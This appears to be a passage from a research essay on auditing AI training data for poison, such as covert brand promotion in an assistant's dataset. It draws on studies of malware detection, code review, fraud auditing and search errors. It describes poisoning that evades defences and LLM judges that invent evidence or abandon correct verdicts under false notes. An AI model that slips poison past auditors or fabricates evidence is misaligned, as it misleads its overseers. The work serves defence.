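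A signature is a short sequence of bytes that analysts have found in a known piece of malware and, ideally, nowhere else. Here it might be part of the server's address. A scanner can look for it without running the file and will rarely raise a false alarm, but will miss the next version if the thief moves to a new server.

A behavioural rule describes what a program does, such as "reads the browser's saved passwords, then sends data to another computer". To apply it, the defender usually runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records the program's actions. The rule still works if the attacker changes the server or rewrites the code, and it would also catch a calculator that steals passwords. It might also flag a legitimate password manager.

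An anomaly detector learns what is normal from harmless programs, without a description of any attack, and flags anything abnormal. It could flag the photo viewer because few photo viewers open the browser's files, but it could also flag a harmless one that has an unusual new feature.

For the tea data, the instruction "look for the word Fernhill" works like a signature, and "look for answers that recommend a product nobody asked about" works like a behavioural rule. A generic auditor is closest to an anomaly detector, although a language model has usually been trained on text about many attacks.

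### Why learned anomaly detectors struggled

By 2010, after many years of research, few organisations relied on learned anomaly detectors to protect their networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this low uptake in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). In principle, an anomaly detector should be the best defence against new attacks, since it doesn't depend on knowing the old ones.

Their main argument was that machine learning is much better at recognising things that resemble its examples than things that don't. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, so it has to treat everything unfamiliar as a possible attack. This would work if its examples covered everything normal, but traffic on real networks varies enormously, and new software or an unusual user can change it suddenly.

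Most anomalies are therefore harmless. Every alarm still takes an analyst's time, and because attacks are rare, most alarms are false even when the false positive rate is low. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual, not whether it is an attack. Researchers had trouble measuring any of this because companies seldom share their traffic and the public test data was old and artificial.

Lecture slides from Stanford list the remedies that Sommer and Paxson proposed. Developers should narrow the detector's scope, prefer classification to outlier detection, and give analysts information that helps them check alarms quickly. They can also use machine learning to find which features matter, then build an ordinary detector around them. Most of this advice amounts to giving the detector more information about what to look for.

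### Antivirus products without updates

Commercial antivirus products combine signatures, broader rules and monitoring of running programs. The testing lab AV-Comparatives used to measure how well this combination worked on new malware. It stopped updating the products on a fixed date, cut off their internet access, and tested them on malware that first appeared shortly afterwards.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) tested 12 products on 1,463 new malicious files and found protection rates from 47% to 99%. Its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) tested 13 products on 1,200 files and found a similar range, from 57% to 98%.

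In 2015, Bitdefender stopped 99% of the malware and wrongly flagged 9 clean files in a separate test. Avast stopped 67% with 77 false alarms, and ThreatTrack stopped 47% with 50. The products must have differed in sensitivity (how well they told malware from clean files) as well as in threshold (how readily they raised an alarm).

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* shows how much a product gains by watching a file run. The lab first scanned 4,138 malicious files that had appeared about a day after the products' last update. For 11 products, it then ran the files that the scan had missed. These products' average protection rate rose from 77% to 85%. PC Tools improved from 53% to 82%, but four products gained nothing. The lab also warned that a product that waits for malware to act may stop it too late.

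These tests are good evidence about new variants of known attacks. They are weaker evidence about new families, because the lab called the 2012 files new variants, chose widespread malware in all three years, and gave no separate results for families that were new to the products.

The latest frozen test on AV-Comparatives' list of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) allowed updates, and the lab stopped collecting files about a month before it tested the products. On average, the products detected 91.2% of 10,000 files in offline scans and 96.8% in online scans, and protected against 99.79% once the lab had run the files that the scans missed. The companies had weeks to study this malware before the test, so the figures measure how well updated products handle recent threats, which is easier than the task in a frozen test.

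### Detectors that age

A learned malware classifier trains on labelled examples of malicious and benign programs. Published classifiers for Android apps had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 combines misses and false alarms and 1 is perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two mistakes commonly inflated such scores. Some researchers had let the classifier train on apps newer than those in the test, which is impossible in real use. Some had used an unrealistic proportion of malware.

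Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules to prevent both mistakes and tested three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Their rules address part of Sommer and Paxson's complaint about evaluation. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even classifiers that developers keep retraining may not perform consistently over time.

Later studies that test in order of time show how fast a classifier can age.

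| Study | Trained classifier | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident* | Decision trees, for Windows programs | F1 of 0.975 | 0.91 after one year |
| *Moirae* (2026) | CL-Malware, for Android apps | Accuracy of 92.5% in 2017 | 61.5% in 2021 |
| *MARD* (2026) | CL-Malware, for Android apps | F1 of about 0.90 in 2017 to 2019 | 0.71 in 2021 |

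The two Android studies also tested language-model agents. The agents in *Moirae* had no training on the labelled apps, and their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in all five years. In *MARD*, the agents' F1 score stayed above 0.84.

This result seems to favor the generic auditor, but the agents' language models had probably been trained on security reports published after 2021, so the malware may not have been new to them.

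Neither study can show exactly which kind of evidence goes out of date. *McNdroid* (2026), a collection of 858,859 apps from 1,354 malware families, should make that easier to find out. It records each app's code, structure and behaviour, so researchers can test how quickly detectors that use each kind of evidence get worse.

### Rules that a language model writes

Saul and colleagues asked whether behavioural rules would keep working longer than a classifier that reads files without running them. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro sandbox records of 4,307 malicious Windows programs, and asked it to identify the behaviours that set each one apart and turn them into rules. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules. The researchers ran them on 7,006 harmless programs and discarded any rule that raised a false alarm or didn't work properly, which left 8,648.

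They then used the rules on programs that appeared over the following year. They classified programs that matched no rules as benign and programs that matched more than six groups of similar rules as malicious. Gemini classified the rest.

| Detector | Malware caught | Honest programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini reading the sandbox record, without rules | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% |
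| Rules, with Gemini judging unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Classifier that never runs the file | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Majority vote of the classifier, the rules and Gemini | 96.4% | 0.03% |

With the rules, Gemini's detection rate fell slightly, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 3.1 for Gemini alone to 4.3 with the rules, so a higher threshold for flagging programs does not explain the change. The comparison is slightly inexact because the figures for Gemini alone come from a random sample of 1,000 programs.

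The gain came from checking how common a suspicious behaviour is among honest programs, as one of Gemini's mistakes shows. Gemini flagged an honest program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which sounds suspicious. When the researchers had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule, the rule also flagged 158 of the 7,006 honest programs. A model judging one program at a time could not know that the behaviour was so common. Somebody auditing the travel assistant's data could run the same check by counting how often trusted answers recommend a brand before treating a recommendation as evidence of poison.

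On average over the year, the plain classifier raised fewer false alarms than the rules. But its F1 score had fallen to 0.91 by the end of the year, while the combined system's stayed at 0.975. Saul and colleagues found that the behavioural rules were better at catching new malware, including new families, because new malware often shares some behaviour with old malware. For example, a program that steals passwords still has to read them, even if all its code has been rewritten.

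Using rules answers two of Sommer and Paxson's objections. The analyst can see from a rule what the program did, and the system looks for behaviour known to be harmful instead of anything unusual. Their concern about false alarms still applies to Gemini without the rules.

### Supplying rules to a language model

Gemini's rules worked in large part as ordinary filters, so a closer parallel to an informed auditor is a language model that reads a description before making its own judgement. Ibiyo, Louangdy and colleagues (2025) tested such a model in *Detecting Malicious Source Code in PyPI Packages with LLMs*, using packages from PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python packages. For each package, their system retrieved the most relevant documents from a collection and added them to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

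They tried three collections: 3,474 security advisories, installation scripts from known malicious packages, and plain-language versions of 6,220 YARA rules, which are signatures that malware analysts write and share.

| Model and extra material | Malicious packages caught | Honest packages flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, nothing extra | 78% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3, nothing extra | 66% | 27% | 1.0 |
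| Llama 3.1 with YARA rules | 55% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 with advisories | 64% | 37% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 with malicious scripts | 58% | 39% | 0.5 |

Ibiyo and colleagues concluded that retrieval itself was at fault, since even real malicious scripts did not help. The experiment can't support that conclusion. The Llama model that worked without extra material apparently had 70 billion parameters, while the one that received it had 8 billion, although the paper is inconsistent about this. The smaller model might have done just as badly without any documents. The advisories were also of little use, because they covered accidental weaknesses in Python packages and no malware.

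The smaller model did far better after fine-tuning on labelled examples, catching 95% of the malicious packages and flagging 1% of the honest ones. But most of the malicious packages came from one dataset and all the honest ones from another, so the model may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart, as Fomin's probes did. *Many hands make light work* (Zeshan, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, reported 99.5% accuracy with a team of cooperating agents, which also beat the versions with retrieval.

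Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, got a very different result with better descriptions. They collected code that existing scanners had flagged, both rightly and wrongly, and had GPT-4.1 summarise it as sequences of actions. From these they extracted 304 patterns. In one malicious pattern, the code connects to another computer and gives it control of the program's input and output. 192 of the patterns occurred only in honest code, and 86 only in malicious code.

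The PyGuard system first checks a package for patterns that are enough to determine whether it is malicious. If it finds none, GPT-4.1 compares the code with similar malicious and benign examples, using notes on how to distinguish the two.

| Test packages | Caught by GPT-4.1 alone | Caught with the patterns | False alarms alone | False alarms with the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 98.4% | 99.1% | 115 | 2 |
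| Later packages | 78.8% | 94.1% | 30 | 5 |
| Disguised code | 98.8% | 99.0% | 637 | 25 |
| JavaScript packages | 94.7% | 97.5% | 15 | 14 |

The disguised packages had scrambled names and hidden text. Without the patterns, GPT-4.1 treated the disguise as evidence of malware and flagged more than 60% of the harmless packages that the researchers had scrambled in the same way. When given the patterns, it flagged about 2.5% of them, so the patterns helped mainly by getting the model to ignore the disguise.

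The JavaScript result is the best evidence of carry-over. Guo and colleagues applied patterns from Python code unchanged to JavaScript, and PyGuard missed 20 malicious packages, while GPT-4.1 alone missed 43. But the attacks had the same purposes in both languages, so the result shows carry-over to a new setting more than to a new class of attack.

The results on later packages call for some caution, because the reported counts imply that GPT-4.1 alone was tested on about 1,100 malicious packages and PyGuard on only about 840. The packages held out from the same collection are a weak test, since attackers often release many packages with identical code and some of the test code had probably appeared in the packages that supplied the patterns. PyGuard also differs from GPT-4.1 alone in its whole procedure, so the patterns may not explain all of its advantage.

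Fixed rules were also less effective against later packages here. GuardDog, a widely used scanner, caught 94% of the malicious packages in the original collection and 68% of the later ones.

PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in the original collection. Better descriptions would not have helped with any of them, because PyGuard reads only a package's own Python code and the harmful code was elsewhere. Eight packages relied on harmful code in a different package, six downloaded it later, and five kept it in files not written in Python.

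Other work on supplied knowledge is harder to apply to poisoned data. Ibiyo and colleagues mention two systems, LProtector and LLM-CloudSec, that give a model entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of coding flaw. But these systems look for programmers' mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide. *CTI-REALM* (2026) mentions that models in an earlier benchmark, CTIArena, answered questions about security threats significantly better when they could look up relevant material, but answering questions about a threat is easier than recognising it in unfamiliar code.

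### Poison that looked normal

Malware detectors are also vulnerable to data poisoning. Developers often label the training files with the verdicts of antivirus products. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, studied what happens when an attacker gets mislabeled files into the training data. The attacker wants the detector to misjudge particular programs, either by passing malware as safe or by flagging a harmless program.

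The researchers poisoned eight detectors, targeting 30 malicious and 30 benign programs. Poison made up at most 3.7% of the training data. The detectors remained almost as accurate as before on other files, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then tried six defences. Five of them deleted the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious, roughly enough to remove all the poison if they had picked the right files. The sixth trained several models on separate parts of the data and combined their votes.

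| Source of the labels | Attack success rate, no defence | With the six defences |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 97.9% | 88.5% to 93.1% |
| 13 antivirus products | 92.1% | 82.1% to 86.7% |

Yang and colleagues explain that most of these defences rely on poison looking abnormal, for example because it stands apart from other files or shares an obvious trigger. Their poisoned files were working programs that closely resembled normal ones. Only the combination of file and label was wrong, so a search for strange files could not detect the poison.

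Somebody who understood the mechanism would know to check the labels instead. Yang and colleagues recommend running files with doubtful labels in a sandbox, recording where each file came from, and limiting the number of near-identical files. They did not test this advice, so it is still unknown how much an informed defender would gain.

### What a sandbox cannot do for training data

Malware is an imperfect guide to poisoned data, mainly because an analyst who doubts a file's label can run the file in a sandbox and see what it does. A curt answer about luggage from a Phantom Transfer dataset has no behavior to observe. The nearest equivalent is to train a model on the suspect data and question it, but this can mislead, as it did with the German number lists.

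Even running a program in a sandbox doesn't reveal harmful behaviour if the test never triggers it. The agents in *Moirae* caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021, partly because some apps never did anything harmful during the test. An auditor who never mentions rain would miss the Fernhill assistant's behaviour for the same reason.

Reading code does not fully replace running it. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), language models read malicious scripts and listed the web addresses and files that the scripts used. The best model's F1 score was 65.4 out of 100, and models did much worse when these details depended on the script's own calculations. Analysts can pass such cases to tools that examine the program more deeply. Poisoned text may contain no hidden address to recover, because its effect comes from what a model learns across thousands of samples.

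The lesson about behavioural rules therefore carries over best to poison that must contain something recognisable in each example. The original Fernhill pairs must recommend tea, just as the photo viewer must read the passwords. A rule that flags unrequested recommendations would catch those pairs and also the contractor who sells boots. No similar rule is available for the curt replies, because nobody has yet identified anything that each reply has to contain.

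Security researchers also have many more real attacks to learn from than auditors of training data do. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, according to Saul and colleagues. When Guo and colleagues ran PyGuard on 8,249 new PyPI packages, it flagged 233, and PyPI's maintainers confirmed that 219 of them were malicious. That is about 2.7% of the packages, whereas a poisoned pretraining corpus may contain fewer than one harmful document in 100,000. Most of the poisoned datasets that auditors can study come from researchers, so rules built from them might fit researchers' habits better than real attackers' habits.

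## Can a description of the attack mislead the auditor?

A description can also make an audit worse. Suppose the travel company warns its auditor that somebody may be promoting tea. The auditor might flag every harmless mention of a hot drink, or concentrate on brand names and overlook a cipher in the same dataset. It might ask the assistant whether Fernhill is the best tea and take a polite "yes" as proof. Or it might find the 200 pairs about rain and stop before it reaches the pairs about boots that another contractor added.

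Hardly anyone has looked for these effects in audits of poisoned data. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people and language models reviewing code, company accounts or images.

### Code reviewers with and without a checklist

One experiment on people comes close to comparing a generic auditor with an informed one. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It could write users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

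One group simply reviewed the code, while the other three had instructions to look for security flaws. Of those three, one also had a general checklist of 22 questions, and another had a tailored checklist of seven questions that were all relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
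| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The three groups of reviewers who were told to think about security found 54% of the flaws, while the group that wasn't told found 12%. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The checklists added little or nothing. Some reviewers read theirs only after finishing the review, and others who missed the MD5 flaw said they hadn't known that MD5 was unsafe. A question about password protection can't help a reviewer who thinks the passwords are already protected. Still, with about 40 people in each group, the tailored checklist's true effect on detection of the MD5 flaw could be anywhere from a 13-percentage-point drop to a 28-point rise.

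Braz and colleagues did not count false alarms. The instruction may have made reviewers better at recognising flaws, or just quicker to complain.

### More alarms without better judgement

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran a similar comparison on six language models and did count false alarms. They used 247 files with a known security flaw and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model checked every file with a neutral request, with a hint that flaws might exist, and with a statement that the file contained a particular type of flaw, which was false for the fixed files.

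| Model | What it was told | Flawed files flagged | Fixed files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Nothing about flaws | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Flaws may exist | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The type of flaw | 83.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing about flaws | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Flaws may exist | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The type of flaw | 97.0% | 92.1% |

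Naming the flaw raised Haiku's true positive rate by 15 points, but Haiku still could barely tell flawed files from fixed ones. It flagged both at nearly the same rate under all three instructions, so its sensitivity (d′) stayed close to zero. A test with only flawed files would have made the description look helpful. Oddly, the hint made Haiku less willing to flag anything. Opus and the other four models flagged nearly every file from the start, so the description could not change their results much.

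The task was hard because the typical fix changed only five lines. Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked 240 of the false alarms by hand and found that about a quarter pointed to a real flaw other than the one the developers had fixed.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight models, using 435 pairs of flawed and fixed code. In one test, the prompt included a note that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable or safe. The table shows how much more often some of the models flagged code when the note read "vulnerable".

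| Model | Flawed code, change in points | Fixed code, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |

GPT 5.2's verdicts shifted in the opposite direction from the one the note suggested, but its true positive and false positive rates still moved together. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the code and the wording of the task. Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt, each extra point of true positives came with 0.99 extra points of false positives. The new alarms were often right by accident. In one test that varied the supposed author, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine flawed samples from safe to vulnerable but clearly identified the real flaw in only two.

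Half of this code was flawed, and only 49% to 55% of the models' alarms were correct, so under every prompt the models were barely better than guessing. This is good evidence that a suspicious note does not help an auditor that can't do the task, but weaker evidence about one that can. Fomin's small monitor did improve when its instructions named indirect injection, probably because an instruction hidden in an email is easy to recognise once the monitor is told to look for one.

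More capable reviewers can also become too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five models that had to accept or reject another model's restaurant recommendation. They caught almost every bad recommendation, but false alarms on good ones rose from 39% to 60% when the recommendation came with a detailed account of how the other model had checked it. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, measured by d′, changed little. Most of the increase in false alarms came from three open-weight models, and two Claude Opus models changed much less. The worst affected model, from the Qwen family, was as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a developer could not have used confidence to filter out these mistakes.

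Much of this suspicion arose because the models often couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three susceptible models when they were given the most elaborate account of the attack. An auditor of training data might similarly raise fewer false alarms if each sample came with its source and purpose.

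The basic remedy is to run the auditor, with exactly the same description, on data known to be clean. This takes a lot of clean data if the poison is rare. If 300 clean samples set off no alarms, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier example of a million documents, the auditor had to keep false alarms to about one in 4,400. To show that it met this standard, it would need to check about 13,000 clean documents without raising an alarm.

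### Searching only where the description points

Financial auditors have long used lists of "red flags" for fraud, but these do not always help. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a company that US regulators had pursued for fraud. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one, and auditors who received a standard audit programme planned less effective checks. In an experiment Karen Pincus published in 1989, auditors with a red-flag questionnaire also did worse on a case of real fraud than those without one.

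A checklist may hide the important signs among reassuring ones. Wood found in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* that irrelevant information lowered senior auditors' estimates of fraud risk more when they used a decision aid than when they did not. The list may also contain the wrong signs. According to North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the benchmarks that auditors use most are worse at identifying fraud than ones they use less often.

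Other kinds of guidance can help. In the 2008 dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when prompted to connect the red flags with the goals of the company's managers. For the travel company, the equivalent would be to ask what a contractor could gain by altering the data. That question could lead an auditor to tea or boots without naming either.

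When people search for specific and general things at once, they can miss many more of the general ones. In the visual search experiments in *How did I miss that?*, twelve people looked for particular objects and for anything in a broad category. They missed 3.6% of the particular objects and 36.6% of the objects from the category. A radiologist who checks a scan for pneumonia can miss an unrelated tumour in a similar way. But the objects from the category were also somewhat harder to find, which may explain part of the gap.

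Nobody seems to have repeated the fraud or visual search experiments with language models as auditors. The closest evidence comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing game, where summaries from Petri led auditors to ask about irrelevant themes and overlook a model's concern for animals.

An auditor can guard against a narrow search by completing a generic audit before it reads the description, and keeping the results. The description can then add to the list of suspect examples but not shorten it. Braz and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which developers reviewed code without a hint and then learned that it contained a flaw. A significant number of those who had missed the flaw then found it. The study had no comparison group, so a second look might have helped even without the hint.

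The order of the two audits matters for human auditors, who can't forget a description once they have read it. If the auditor is a language model, the developer can run the generic audit at any time by starting a fresh copy that hasn't seen the description. Both audits have to share one allowance for false alarms, but in the earlier example with 100 features, splitting it equally kept most of the benefit of a correct description and most of the protection against a wrong one.

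### Finding what the description predicts

An auditor's questions can elicit the behaviour it expects to find, as when Petri drew apparently loyal answers from a model with no secret loyalty. Expectations can also change how an auditor interprets evidence it has already collected.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as transferring a database. The judges could run code and inspect the agent's files. Each judge first made three attempts, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then started again with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

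According to the paper's summary, false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they overturned 18% across all the tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the agent because the expert had failed it. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' wrong reversals, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Two open-weight judges also often invented evidence, or stopped looking as soon as something seemed to support the note.

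The Claude judges did no better when they investigated for longer. They were slightly more likely to be misled by the note when they had taken more steps, but this may only be because difficult cases take more steps and are easier to get wrong.

Sonnet reported many more errors when a note asserted that a certain type of error was present than when it asked the judge to check for one. Words such as "might" also weakened the effect. A developer should therefore write "check whether any answers promote a brand" rather than "this dataset promotes a brand", unless somebody has already established that it does. Brown and colleagues counted how many more types of error the judge reported but did not establish which reports were wrong, so the milder wording may have reduced correct reports as well as false ones.

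They then tried four ways of making Sonnet less dependent on the note.

| Precaution | Right verdicts that a false note overturned | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to trust earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

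Even without a precaution, a true note was less than twice as likely as a false one to change the verdict. The instruction not to trust earlier verdicts prevented most of the damage from false notes, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of true ones, probably because it made the judge give less weight to all notes. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it may work less well against other misleading information.

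A developer can test for this problem by giving the auditor deliberately wrong descriptions. Lamerton and Roger did something similar when they replaced the real target with other politicians. To check the travel assistant, the developer could run the same audit for Fernhill and for 19 other brands of tea. If the poison had no effect and the brands were otherwise alike, Fernhill would rank first by chance one time in 20.

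Wrong descriptions are especially useful because false accusations seem to mislead judges more than false reassurance does. On four of the five sets of tasks, Brown and colleagues found it easier to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work. The exception was a set of programming tasks, where the agent had usually run tests that passed.

### Stopping after the first find

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that after finding one abnormality in an image they were more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfied them and they stopped looking.

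In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the theory with faint pictures of faces hidden in photographs of forests. Some photographs contained one face that was hard to see, and others contained the same face along with an easier one. Sixty people with no training in radiology found the difficult face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the easier face was also present. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

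Early stopping seems to have caused much of this. When untrained participants missed the difficult face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had found the easier one. People who stopped sooner after finding one face also tended to miss the second more often.

Earlier results were less consistent. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (2020) that the usual measure of these misses exaggerates them. When they corrected two of their own sets of results, the effect was no longer significant. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same kind of correction and still found a clear effect in both groups.

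*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), found mixed support for early stopping as the cause of missed targets and described two other possible causes. The first target may still be taking up the searcher's attention and memory, or finding it may prompt the searcher to look for similar ones. In the second case, an auditor who had just found 200 recommendations for tea might notice the boots but miss a cipher. This possibility is more worrying for an informed auditor, because a description of the attack could have the same effect before the auditor has found anything.

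Expectations also affect how people search. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which people who did not expect a second target stopped searching sooner. In *Great expectations*, small differences in the initial instructions changed one measure of second-target misses, although the groups found both targets about equally often. A developer could easily tell the auditor that a dataset may contain more than one attack, but the benefit is uncertain.

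The evidence is better for removing what the searcher has already found. According to Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared once found. In one experiment, the researchers showed the image again later without the first target, and people found the remaining one as often as if it had been the only target from the start. A developer could delete the 200 tea pairs and have the auditor start again on the rest.

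Language models may not have the same limits on attention, and nobody appears to have tested them on datasets with two separate attacks. Some of the judges Brown and colleagues studied did stop at the first sign that supported the note, a related failure that involves only one question.

Separate auditors could reduce both early stopping and narrow searches. One could look for covert advertising, another for ciphers, and a third could work without a description. Pooling the findings of many agents helped in Anthropic's version of the Marks game. But those agents all had the same instructions, so the result does not show how much different descriptions would add. More auditors also produce more false alarms, so each one needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

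The auditors should also finish their own work before they see anyone else's conclusions. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, an assertion from an earlier language-model judge had less influence than one from an expert, but still had a substantial effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models comparing pairs of answers with invented labels similarly favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over those labelled as a language model's. Removing such labels before a final auditor compares the reports would at least stop it from choosing a conclusion because of who supposedly wrote it.
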